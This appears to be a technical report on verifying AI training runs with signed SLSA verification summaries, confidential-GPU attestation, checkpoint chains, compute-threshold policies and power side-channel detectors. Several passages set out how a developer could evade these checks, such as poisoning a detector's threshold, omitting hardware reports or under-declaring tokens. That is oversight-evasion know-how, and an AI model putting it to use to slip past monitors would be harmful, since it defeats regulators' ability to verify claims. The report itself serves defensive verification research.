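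The same guidance lets a consumer set the highest level it will accept from each issuer. If an issuer claims Source Level 3 but the consumer trusts it only up to Level 2, the consumer treats its summaries as Level 2. An audit firm's custom values have no order, so a customer could not apply such a limit to them directly, but it could keep a list of the values it accepts from each firm.

The guest post also includes a summary from a second verifier, which combines the source, build and release records for one package. The summary has a policy digest and lists all its inputs, but omits the required resource URI. The accompanying program for end users rejects summaries older than a set limit, which is 24 hours in the example. A user who doubts the verdict can rerun the whole verification from the recorded inputs, which is a strong safeguard but requires access to the evidence.

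### The state of adoption

Other issuers publish summaries alongside the records they summarise. Docker lists a SLSA verification summary among the attestations that may accompany its hardened container images, along with full SLSA provenance, component lists and scan results. SLSA's source-tool, a proof of concept for projects on GitHub, issues a summary for every commit on a protected branch. It stores the summary in the repository, together with the detailed provenance for the higher levels. Relying on these summaries saves readers effort and loses them little, because they can still check the underlying records.

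All of these issuers describe summaries for conventional software: machine images, packages, container images and source code. None of their documentation shows one for a trained model or a training run. Model development may also fit existing policies poorly. Google says iterative work on machine-learning code is not well suited to human review before deployment, and that it uses alternative controls for it.

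The GKE summaries are the closest precedent for the training case, because customers receive a verdict without the evidence. They show that a company can publish signed verdicts for its releases and that customers can check them with free software. But GKE customers already trust Google to run their machines, so accepting Google's verdict on an image requires little additional trust. The customer and the regulator in the training case do not trust the developer in that way.

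SignPath is closer to an outside auditor. According to its *SLSA Attestations*, clients can rely on the build properties it reports without trusting the software's publisher, but they must trust the hosted build system that ran the build and SignPath itself, which issues both the provenance and the summary. SignPath will not attest builds from systems that its customers operate. A developer that trains on its own cluster is in the same position as those customers, so an audit firm would need hardware evidence strong enough to replace the independent build system that SignPath relies on.

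## The evidence a training run on confidential GPUs can produce

An audit firm that appraises the developer's 70-billion-parameter model after training must work from records that the developer's machines signed. It needs proof that known software ran on genuine hardware, which chip makers' services already help provide. It also needs a cryptographic link between what that software read and the checkpoint it wrote. Researchers have produced such a link on a single machine, but extending it to a cluster is still an open problem.

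### One machine, from launch to signature

*PAL*M* describes the process for a server with an Intel processor and a confidential GPU.

1. The hypervisor chooses an image for the confidential virtual machine, and Intel's TDX module measures it before launch, so a developer that controls the hypervisor cannot hide which image it loaded.
2. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the virtual machine. The GPU and the virtual machine then agree on session keys using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They communicate only through this encrypted session, so the host can't swap in another GPU halfway through the job.
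3. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, including whether confidential mode is on.
4. The training software hashes its inputs as they enter protected memory, trains the model, and hashes the result before it leaves.
5. The software passes those hashes to the TDX module, together with the name of the operation and the challenge from whoever requested the evidence. They go into the report-data field, which the processor leaves free for software to fill.
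6. The processor authenticates a local report that contains this field and the launch measurement. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave checks the local report and signs the final quote.

The report-data field holds 64 bytes, enough for two SHA-256 digests. A training job has more hashes than that, so in practice the software has to put a digest of the full list of hashes in the field and supply the list separately.

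The processor does not check what the 64 bytes mean. Software could fill the field with invented hashes and still get a valid quote, so the verifier has to know that the measured image contains software that records its work accurately. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system that does not use GPUs, addresses this by listing which claims each approved program may make. Its verifier rejects a claim about training data from a program approved only to measure accuracy.

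*PAL*M* uses Tamarin, an automated tool for analysing security protocols, to show that someone who controls the host cannot forge or replay this evidence undetected. The proof treats the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit. It also assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware, which is a strong assumption when the developer owns the building.

### Binding a checkpoint to its inputs

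*PAL*M* expresses the training claim as an equation:

*M* = Train(*D*, *T*, *A*, *K*)

The evidence contains the GPU's report and hashes of the trained model, the dataset, the training configuration, the model architecture and the tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model reads. If the model's hash matches the checkpoint named in a summary, the verifier can conclude that the measured software produced that checkpoint from inputs with the other four hashes.

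The verifier can reach this conclusion without seeing the dataset, but the hash of a secret dataset is uninformative on its own. The verifier has to compare it with a reference value from someone it trusts, or find the same hash in other evidence. The system can produce similar evidence for preprocessing a dataset or calculating statistics about it. For example, a developer could prove that the dataset with a given hash has certain proportions of each language and that the model was trained on that dataset.

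Large datasets complicate the hashing because they don't fit in protected memory. If the software hashed the whole file first and trained afterwards, the host could alter records on the disk in between. The software therefore has to hash each record at the moment of use. But training software usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. *PAL*M* instead uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the individual records:

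*H*(*D*) = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*

Each *d* is a record, the number after ‖ is its position in the dataset, and *q* is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the software can shuffle the records. The position numbers make reordering by the host detectable. If the host swaps the first two records on the disk, software that requests record 1 receives *d*₂ and multiplies in *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 1), which changes the final value.

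This works only if the software reads every record exactly once, and developers of language models often repeat some sources and use only part of others. If a run reads a complete source three times, that source's contribution to the hash is cubed, and a verifier who knows about the repetition could in principle correct for it. But if the run stops partway through a source, the verifier cannot derive the expected value from the hash of the complete source. For this case, the researchers suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets software check any single record against one published value. The tree would show that each record belonged to the declared dataset, but the software would also have to log which records it used.

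The system can compute a multiset hash and an ordinary SHA-256 digest from the same data and sign them together, in case the dataset's owner published only the digest. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of books.

### What the measurements cost

The researchers tested their system on one server with a single H100 GPU. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and fine-tuned three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of weights. The table shows results for datasets that the software read from disk.

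| Operation | Time without measurement | Time with measurement | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.40% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 361.8 minutes | 369.6 minutes | 2.09% |
| Calculating a statistic over BookCorpus | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes | 42.50% |

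The percentages are shares of the time with measurement. The BookCorpus calculation took 74% longer with measurement than without it. The comparison machine was already running in confidential mode, so these figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

*PAL*M* reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, but two of its detailed results, both for Llama, are slightly higher, at 11.24% for a standard knowledge test and 11.39% for a chat session. Datasets small enough to load into protected memory need only one ordinary hash, and the overhead for training GPT-2 then falls to 0.014%.

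The relative overhead varies so much because the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record whatever the operation. That adds little to GPT-2 training, which takes 43 milliseconds per record, but a great deal to the BookCorpus statistic, which takes under 4.

Hashing would probably not be a serious obstacle for the 70-billion-parameter model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a 1,024-token record takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ operations. Eight GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 0.13 seconds. Hashing would add roughly 2% to that time, even if a single processor core did all of it while the GPUs waited.

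### Putting the hashes in a SLSA document

The audit firm's summary can list SLSA provenance among its inputs, so it would help if the hardware attested to a document in that format. Kettle, by Arko and Asad, does this for compiled software. It writes the provenance in a canonical form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and computes the SHA-256 digest of the result. The digest fills the first 32 bytes of the report-data field, and the requester's nonce goes in the rest.

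A verifier then makes three checks:

1. The hardware report has a valid signature from a genuine chip, an approved launch measurement and the right nonce.
2. The digest of the provenance document matches the first 32 bytes of the report-data field.
3. The digests of the files match those in the provenance document.

Kettle does not handle GPUs, but a developer could adapt the method for training. The document's subject would be the checkpoint files, and its dependencies would include the dataset, the tokenizer and the training code. It could also list a digest of each GPU report, since the GPUs can sign their reports before the software finishes the document, but not the processor's quote, which the processor signs only after the software has computed the document's digest.

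Including the digests of the GPU reports in the provenance would partly fix a weakness in the VSA format. The list of input attestations is optional, and even a verifier that provides one can arguably leave out the raw hardware reports. With the digests included, a verifier that lists the provenance also commits itself to the GPU reports, though it still needs a separate entry for the quote. Standard SLSA software would need changes to read this provenance, because Kettle uses the hardware report as the signature and does not put the provenance in a signed envelope.

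Kettle also suggests a way to handle secret training code. Its virtual machine image is public and doesn't depend on what the user compiles. Anyone can rebuild the image from source and calculate its expected measurement. An AI developer could likewise publish a small recording program and have it load the secret training code as one more hashed input. The verifier would recognise the recorder's measurement without calculating a reference value for the secret code.

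The secret code would run in the same virtual machine as the recorder and might tamper with it. Arko and Asad plan to run builds in an inner sandbox but have not yet implemented one. Until the recorder has that protection, the verifier would need to inspect the training code.

### Services that have already appraised the evidence

The audit firm can use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service instead of interpreting every chip report itself. The service compares GPU evidence with reference values and returns a signed result. The result includes the driver and firmware versions, certificate status, whether debugging was off and whether the measurements matched. It contains nothing about the training code, the dataset or the model.

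Intel's Trust Authority can check processor and GPU evidence together (Intel, 2026). The customer's software collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs and sends it in one request. Intel checks the processor's quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. It then verifies the signature on NVIDIA's result and embeds that result in its own signed token. One request can cover at most eight GPUs, so the 4,096-GPU cluster would need 512 requests to cover every GPU once.

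If the audit firm relies on these tokens, its VSA summarises Intel's verdict, which includes NVIDIA's verdict on the GPU reports. The customer then has to trust both companies to run their services correctly as well as to make sound chips. The firm could reduce this dependence by checking the raw reports itself, but it would still need NVIDIA's reference values. Intel's optional local verifier appraises GPU evidence without sending it to NVIDIA's appraisal service, but it also gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A standard VSA does not show which method the firm used, so the firm should specify it in the policy.

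The firm should also keep the raw evidence, because it cannot repeat an appraisal from a token that contains only the result. A draft format from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff has an optional field for the raw evidence. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common result for an Azure virtual machine and its confidential GPUs. The result includes an overall status, a separate appraisal of each component, and a field that records whether the verifier could prove that the components belong together.

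Their sample result shows why a verifier should read more than the overall status. The status is "affirming", the value for a successful appraisal, but the processor section describes the platform as "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories. The GPU section also lists two measured components for which the verifier found no reference values. The sample is only an illustration, but a firm that copied its overall status into a VSA would issue a PASSED result that omitted these findings.

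The format is for deciding whether to release a secret, such as a decryption key, to a virtual machine. Kostal and colleagues make three assumptions that suit this purpose but cause problems for training:

- The set of devices stays fixed after launch, and the system blocks any attempt to add a GPU.
- The result describes the machine only at the time it collected the evidence. Later changes require a new appraisal.
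- GPUs do not share confidential data with one another over direct links such as NVLink.

The last assumption rules out the usual way of training on an eight-GPU server, where the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink. Blackwell systems can encrypt those links, but the audit firm would need a result format that covers them. NVIDIA's results can identify each GPU's connections to the NVLink switches, which might help the firm determine which GPUs could communicate.

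### Covering the whole run

The audit firm cannot rely on one round of evidence from the start of training, because the run may take weeks and the developer will restart it when hardware fails. *PAL*M* signs its evidence only when an operation finishes, so if the whole run were treated as one operation, a crash would leave no evidence of the work done before it.

The developer could instead divide the run into segments that each end with a saved checkpoint. Every segment would produce evidence with the hash of the checkpoint it started from and the hash of the one it saved. The firm would then check that:

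1. the first segment started from newly initialised weights and not from an existing model;
2. each later segment started from exactly the checkpoint that the previous one saved;
3. the last segment produced the checkpoint named in the summary.

This chain makes a hidden later stage of training detectable. If the developer continued training on other machines after the last recorded segment, the released checkpoint's digest would not match the one in the evidence. If the developer trained on other machines between two recorded segments, the output hash of the earlier segment would not match the input hash of the later one.

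*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links the stages of a model's development in this way. Each signed record includes hashes of the records for its inputs, and an append-only public log stores the records so nobody can quietly replace one. The system added less than 8% to training time in tests that fine-tuned two existing types of language model.

If a run is restarted, the saved state has to include more than the weights. Most training methods also keep running averages of past updates, called the optimiser state, and use them to calculate the next update. The definitions in *PAL*M* do not list this state. If the evidence left it out, a developer could alter it during a restart to influence the later weights without breaking the chain. The released files usually omit the optimiser state, so the developer would also need evidence for the final step that extracts the weights.

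#### Many machines

Dividing the run into segments still leaves the problem of coordinating 512 virtual machines. In a typical large run, each machine processes different data and calculates how the weights should change. The machines then combine these proposed changes, called gradients, so the new weights depend on all of them. Evidence from one machine can identify the data it read, but the *PAL*M* definition has no entry for gradients from other machines.

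The developer could add an undeclared machine, training on undeclared data, to the 512 declared ones. Its gradients would affect the final model, but the declared machines could all still produce valid evidence with accurate hashes of their own data. To prevent this, each machine would have to accept gradients only from machines whose evidence it had checked, and record those machines' identities in its own evidence.

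Arko and Asad use a method that could help the 512 training machines identify one another when they connect. When a Kettle user wants to send secret source code, the virtual machine creates a key pair and puts a digest of the public key and a nonce in its report-data field. The user can then open an encrypted connection that ends inside that particular machine. The training machines would also have to protect a very large volume of traffic without slowing the run too much.

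If each machine reads a separate part of the dataset, the verifier can multiply the parts' multiset hashes to get the hash of the whole dataset. Model hashes are harder to combine, because large runs usually split the model across GPUs and each machine may save only some of the checkpoint's files. The firm would have to match every file in the summary's subject to the machine that wrote it. *PAL*M* leaves proofs of distributed training to future work and lists corrupted machines and the complexity of verification as unsolved problems.

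#### Replaced hardware and the volume of evidence

When the developer replaces a failed GPU, the affected virtual machine has to restart and produce new evidence with the new GPU's identity. The firm will therefore see more than 4,096 GPU identities over the whole run, and it needs a list of the GPUs in use during each segment. Otherwise, the developer could claim that an extra GPU was a replacement.

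If the run lasts 60 days and the developer saves a checkpoint every two hours, there are 720 segments. With 4,608 signed reports for each, the firm has to process about 3.3 million reports, or 368,640 requests to Intel's service. Producing the reports takes little time, since the single-GPU system obtained its signed evidence in about a second. The firm can also automate the checking, but it has to decide beforehand how to handle missing reports. If one machine fails to produce evidence for a segment, the firm cannot tell from the other 511 machines' reports whether that machine did anything wrong.

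#### Work that left no trace in the checkpoint

Even an unbroken chain covers only the checkpoint's direct ancestry. If the developer finds a problem on day 20 and resumes from the day 18 checkpoint, the chain leading to the released model omits the two abandoned days, which used 196,608 GPU-hours. It also omits failed runs and preliminary experiments.

The chain can establish only a minimum for the total computation the developer used. That limit doesn't matter to a customer who only wants to know where the checkpoint came from, but a regulator who wants to know the total would need separate evidence of everything the cluster did, including the work that the developer discarded.

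A model can also influence a checkpoint without appearing as one of its ancestors. If the developer used an undeclared model to write part of the training data, the chain would contain the hash of that data but no record of the model. To find the model, the firm would have to extend the evidence back to the dataset's creation.

### What researchers have demonstrated

The three systems that produce hardware-backed evidence of training have all worked at a far smaller scale than the 4,096-GPU case.

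| System | Hardware covered by the evidence | Largest training job |
|---|---|---|
| Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues | Intel processor | Image classifier with 14.7 million parameters |
| Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues | Intel processor | Fine-tuning of BERT and BGE reranker models |
| *PAL*M* | Intel processor and one H100 | Training of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters; LoRA fine-tuning of Llama with 8 billion |

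The 70-billion-parameter model has more than 560 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model. The number of machines is a larger difference, since Spoczynski and colleagues also leave training across several machines to future work. The existing results show that one machine can bind a model to its inputs with reasonable overhead, but not that hundreds of machines can do so together.

Hardware also limits what evidence a developer can produce. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the most recent platforms, such as NVIDIA's B200, fully support confidential computing across processors and GPUs. The H100 and H200 have to pass data through encrypted bounce buffers, which slows training substantially. Earlier GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode, so a developer whose cluster uses them could not produce the GPU reports.

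Ge and colleagues propose a way to use those older GPUs. A confidential virtual machine on the processor keeps the official copy of the model and sends the heavy calculations to untrusted GPUs. It then repeats a random sample of the calculations to check the GPUs' results. Checking 5% of the steps, for example, would give it about a 92% chance of catching a developer that falsified 50 of them. The method increased language model training time by 4.4% to 14.9%, while training entirely on the protected processor took eight to nine times as long.

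The system checks that a developer added the noise required for differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about any one record. Its threshold is 50 falsified steps because the attacks tested achieved little with fewer. Someone hiding undeclared training data might gain more from 50 steps, so a verifier could not simply reuse that threshold. Repeating even a few training steps of a 70-billion-parameter model on a processor would also be slow.

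The newest systems treat a whole rack as one computer. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, reported in October that its software runs on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in a rack. The results measure how fast the racks run finished models, so they are not evidence that a rack can train one in confidential mode. If developers train confidentially on such racks, GPUs in different virtual machines may share the same NVLink network, so the audit firm will have to decide whether to appraise each virtual machine or the whole rack.

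## What "passed" can mean for a trained model

Suppose a developer trains two models on the same cluster, one on licensed text and the other on stolen customer emails. If the cluster meets the requirements for SLSA Build Level 3, both models can qualify for that level. The level depends on how hard it is to forge the platform's records, not on what data the developer used or how much computation the training took.

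At Level 3, SLSA requires a complete record of the parameters set by the platform's users, which for a training run might include the learning rate and the number of steps. It does not require a complete list of the datasets, because datasets count as dependencies.

A training summary therefore needs custom values under verifiedLevels, and the parties have to agree beforehand, through the policy, on what those values mean.

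### A policy for the 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose the regulator wants assurance that the developer used approved training code, every GPU ran in confidential mode, every dataset was on an approved list, and training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The audit firm could turn these requirements into the following policy.

```
TRAINING POLICY, EDITION 4

approved_recorders = list R2, sha256 41d0...
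approved_code      = list C9, sha256 7be3...
approved_datasets  = list D7, sha256 c85a...

for each segment of the run:
    the recorder's measurement is in approved_recorders
    the training code's digest is in approved_code
    for each GPU in the segment:
        its report is genuine and matches the reference values
        confidential mode is on and debugging is off
    each dataset's digest is in approved_datasets
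    the starting checkpoint is the one the previous segment saved
        (for the first segment: newly initialised weights)

the last segment saved the checkpoint named in the summary

parameters = number of weights in the checkpoint
tokens     = total of the recorder's token counts
6 x parameters x tokens < 10^25

if any line is false or any report is missing: FAILED
otherwise: PASSED
```

The recorder is the small public program that loads the secret training code and hashes its inputs. The policy covers the whole chain of segments because a rule for only the last segment would let the developer use any data in the earlier ones.

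The rule on missing reports is probably too strict, because an honest developer could easily lose a few of the 3,317,760 hardware reports from a 60-day run. But if the policy allowed one report in a thousand to be missing, the developer could lose 3,317 of them. One server produces nine reports per segment, so it could go unreported for 368 of the 720 segments, about half the run, and feed in undeclared data throughout that time. A limit on missing reports for each server would be safer than a limit for the whole cluster.

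### The compute calculation

The policy estimates the computation from the size of the model and the amount of text it read:

6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15 × 10¹² tokens) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 63% of the limit. The inputs to the calculation have different kinds of support.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per parameter per token | 6 | Rule of thumb: two to process the token, four to work out how to change the weights | Assumed |
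| Parameters | 70 billion | Count of the weights in the checkpoint files | Measured |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | The recorder's counter | Measured, but only if the recorder counts tokens |
| Computation outside the recorded chain | 0 | The developer's statement | Declared |

The parameter count has the best support, since a customer with the files can repeat the count. The factor of six is reasonable for a conventional model that uses all its weights on every token. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can raise the factor to about eight. The total would then be 8.4 × 10²⁴, still under the limit.

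The token count is the easiest input to falsify. If the recorder hashes the data but does not count tokens, the firm may have to accept the developer's figure. A developer that trained on 24 trillion tokens but declared 15 trillion would pass by a wide margin, even though its true total was just over 10²⁵.

The firm cannot catch this from the number of GPUs and the length of the run alone. If each GPU can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, 4,096 of them could perform up to 2.1 × 10²⁵ in 60 days, about twice the limit. The declared run would need the GPUs to average 30% of their maximum speed, and the 24-trillion-token run would need 47%. Both are plausible, so the firm needs the recorder's count.

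The zero in the last row is the weakest input. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also spend heavily on generating synthetic data, on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and on teaching models to reason, and rules often don't count this compute. If such work made up more than 37% of the 70-billion-parameter model's total compute, that total would exceed 10²⁵ even though the calculation was correct for pre-training.

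### The resulting summary

If the evidence satisfies every rule, the audit firm can issue the summary below. To keep it short, the example uses a checkpoint with two files and shortened digests. Descriptions in angle brackets replace addresses and fixed identifiers.

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "weights-1-of-2", "digest": { "sha256": "5e1f..." } },
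    { "name": "weights-2-of-2", "digest": { "sha256": "a90c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA verification summary, version 1>",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": {
      "id": "<the firm's training-appraisal service>",
      "version": { "report-checker": "2.4.1" }
    },
    "timeVerified": "2026-03-03T14:00:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "<download address of release 1.0>",
    "policy": {
      "uri": "<address of the training policy, edition 4>",
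      "digest": { "sha256": "d27b..." }
    },
    "inputAttestations": [
      { "uri": "<provenance for the run>",
        "digest": { "sha256": "08c4..." } },
      { "uri": "<index of hardware reports>",
        "digest": { "sha256": "f361..." } }
    ],
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": [
      "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED",
      "AUDITOR_TRAINING_RUN_APPRAISED",
      "AUDITOR_DATASETS_ON_LIST_D7",
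      "AUDITOR_RECORDED_COMPUTE_BELOW_1E25"
    ],
    "slsaVersion": "1.2"
  }
}
```

The firm then puts this statement in an envelope and signs it. The second input is a file that lists the digest of every hardware report. At 32 bytes each, the digests take up about 106 megabytes. The file's single digest commits the firm to all 3.3 million reports.

The custom values give customers more information than a bare pass. A customer that cares only about the data can look for the dataset value, and the word RECORDED in the last value indicates that the figure excludes work outside the chain. If the final week is missing, the firm should withhold AUDITOR_TRAINING_RUN_APPRAISED rather than rely on a separate warning value such as AUDITOR_FINAL_WEEK_MISSING. Customers' software checks that the value it wants is present, so it would find the stronger value and ignore the warning.

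A summary cannot show a partial pass. If the model satisfied the dataset rule but exceeded the compute limit, both the result and the entry under verifiedLevels would be FAILED. To report the dataset result on its own, the firm would need a separate policy for the dataset rule and a second summary.

### What a compute figure is worth

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for one family of these models. After the disclosure, he revised several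 assumptions, including the numerical precision of training and how fully the GPUs were used.

In a similar case in 2025, Anthropic contacted the writer Ethan Mollick to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, and Willison (2025) reproduces Mollick's correction. In both cases the public had only the developer's word for the better figure. A summary backed by hardware evidence would give them stronger reason to believe it, and could confirm that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact number. That might make disclosure easier, since Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that publishing its figures puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

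The same disclosure weakens the case for using compute to judge what a model can do. Some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier, so a policy with that limit would have passed them. McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, but better algorithms could make a lower threshold outdated too.

A figure for pre-training alone is even less informative. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models that scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index despite having nearly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The audit firm's recorder would also have to cover that stage, and the formula would have to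 count the text the model generates while practising.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny, such as capability evaluations. On that view, a pass on the compute rule means that the model fell below the threshold, not that it is safe.

### How well the evidence supports each claim

The audit firm can put any claim it likes in a policy, but the hardware evidence supports some claims much better than others.

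| Claim | Support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code ran on genuine GPUs in confidential mode | Measurements, code digest and GPU reports | Strong |
| The run read these datasets | Hashes that the recorder took as it read the data | Strong |
| The data were lawful or safe | A match with someone else's list | As strong as the list |
| No other training took place | Nothing in this evidence | None |

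The two strong ratings assume that the chips are sound and that developers can extend the single-machine methods to a cluster.

For the claim about lawful or safe data, the firm depends on what *PAL*M* calls a trusted authority, a party that supplies the reference values for a property. Intel and NVIDIA can do this for their own firmware because they wrote it and know what its measurements should be. Nobody knows a large collection of web pages that well. A publisher can confirm that it licensed a particular file, but someone would have to search the web pages for personal data or dangerous instructions, and could miss some. The digest then proves that the developer used the file that person examined, including anything they missed.

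A list of digests is also inflexible. If the developer removes one offensive document from an approved dataset, the digest changes and the improved dataset fails. The policy could instead accept evidence that approved software produced the new dataset from a listed one. *PAL*M* can generate this evidence for preprocessing.

### Looking for undeclared training

Even a perfect set of reports from the declared run cannot rule out that the developer later trained a second model on the same GPUs, or trained one on GPUs it never disclosed.

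Some researchers have tried to detect undeclared work by monitoring GPUs from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the auxiliary power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The operator declares that the GPU is only running a finished language model or idle, and the verifier wants to know whether it is secretly training a model. The operator controls all the software but cannot touch the probe.

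Kimpson's detector learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of secret training. It divides the recording into five-second windows and scores how unusual each one is. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in separate recordings of declared work. The detector raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

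Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training: alternating it with declared work, running both at once, altering the timing of the training steps in two ways, and lowering the GPU's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

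The more common approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with recordings of electrical current from 17 models. Their classifier was 97% accurate on unfamiliar model families, but it caught only 48–88% of one kind of disguised training it had not seen before. A second test, which looked for individual updates to the weights, raised this to at least 98%. Kimpson did not test that disguise, so the results do not show which approach is better.

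Kimpson's detector depends heavily on its recordings of declared work, and it can fail in two ways:

- When the recordings omitted idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. The verifier would notice this immediately.
- When idle time helped to set the threshold but was missing from the recordings the detector had learned from, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It raised no false alarms, so the verifier would have no sign of a problem.

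An operator could cause the second kind of failure on purpose. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold was enough to hide one of the runs in which training and declared work shared the GPU. A verifier who tested the detector by openly running ordinary training would have missed the problem, because the detector still flagged more than 99.66% of that training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and test with work that closely resembles the declared work.

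The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. False alarms could be a serious problem at a larger scale. If each of the developer's 4,096 GPUs raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 465 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it comes from a single false alarm, and the test included less than half an hour of the model generating text. A genuine alarm would show only that the GPU had done undeclared work, because the detector responded to non-AI programs as well as to training.

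In the audit firm's case, the declared work is itself training. Kimpson did not test that situation, and one result suggests it would be much harder. When ordinary training made up 7% of the recordings the detector learned from, it flagged none of the windows from a separate run of the same kind. A monitor that has learned to accept the developer's declared training might well accept undeclared training too. The method looks more useful for the months before and after the run, when the developer says the GPUs are serving customers or idle. The verifier would have to install its probes beforehand, and the probes would not cover GPUs it did not know about.

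Another option is to account for all of a company's computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the GPU-hours and purpose of every workload for auditors to check. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total GPU-hours, a year's error on the 4,096-GPU cluster would be about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than a third of what the declared 60-day run used. Accounting with that error could show a regulator that the developer had not secretly repeated the whole run on the cluster, but it could miss a smaller run.

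### When the policy does not fit

The customer and the regulator can draw the conclusion they want from the summary only if its policy expresses what they need. Even an honest verifier with complete evidence can issue a misleading pass if the policy is secret, if the developer wrote it, or if someone has changed it.

If the policy is secret, a customer who sees AUDITOR_TRAINING_RUN_APPRAISED cannot tell whether the firm checked the datasets at all. The firm could publish the policy without exposing the developer's methods, because edition 4 contains only general rules and the digests of three lists. The lists themselves could stay confidential, as long as the policy also states who approves their entries and on what grounds. If the firm checks only a sample of the hardware reports, it should publish the sample size but not which reports it will choose.

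SLSA requires a summary to identify its policy but doesn't restrict who may write the policy. A developer could therefore write one that is public and precise but useless to the regulator. Suppose reinforcement learning brought the model's total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would still pass, with 6.3 × 10²⁴, if the developer's policy counted only pre-training, and every statement in the summary would be true.

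The relying party should therefore set the policy, preferably before training starts. If the regulator asks for a token count after the run and the recorder did not keep one, the firm cannot recover it from the hashes. A large developer may have hundreds of customers, few of whom could insist on their own rules, so a regulator or an industry body could write a common policy for them. A customer with unusual needs could still ask the firm to apply a different policy to the stored evidence, which should take far less work than collecting it again.

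Policies also change for good reasons, as Anthropic's move from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ illustrates. If the firm replaces the document at the same address, customers can detect the change from the policy digest. But they cannot recover the old text from it, so the firm should keep every edition available and customers should save the one they relied on.

The digest protects only the document itself. If edition 4 gave just the address of the approved dataset list, the firm could add a dataset to the list the day before an appraisal and remove it the day after without changing the policy digest. Edition 4 prevents this by including the digest of each list.

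## What a summary hides and what it still reveals

Customers get the audit firm's one-page summary for the 70-billion-parameter model instead of 3.3 million hardware reports, so they see very little of the evidence. Outsiders can still use some of the summary's fields to work out facts that the developer may want to keep secret. How much they can learn depends largely on choices that SLSA leaves to the firm.

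### What the evidence exposes

The table gives examples from NVIDIA's attestation results, the draft result format by Kostal and colleagues, and the developer's own recorder.

| Claim | What it reveals | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| platform_instance_id | Which physical server ran the job | Competitors |
| ueid | Which individual GPU signed the report | Competitors |
| x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis | How the GPUs connect to the NVLink switches | Competitors |
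| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | The driver release, such as 550.90.07 | Attackers |
| azurevm_osdistro and azurevm_osversion_major | The operating system of an Azure machine, such as Debian 13 | Attackers |
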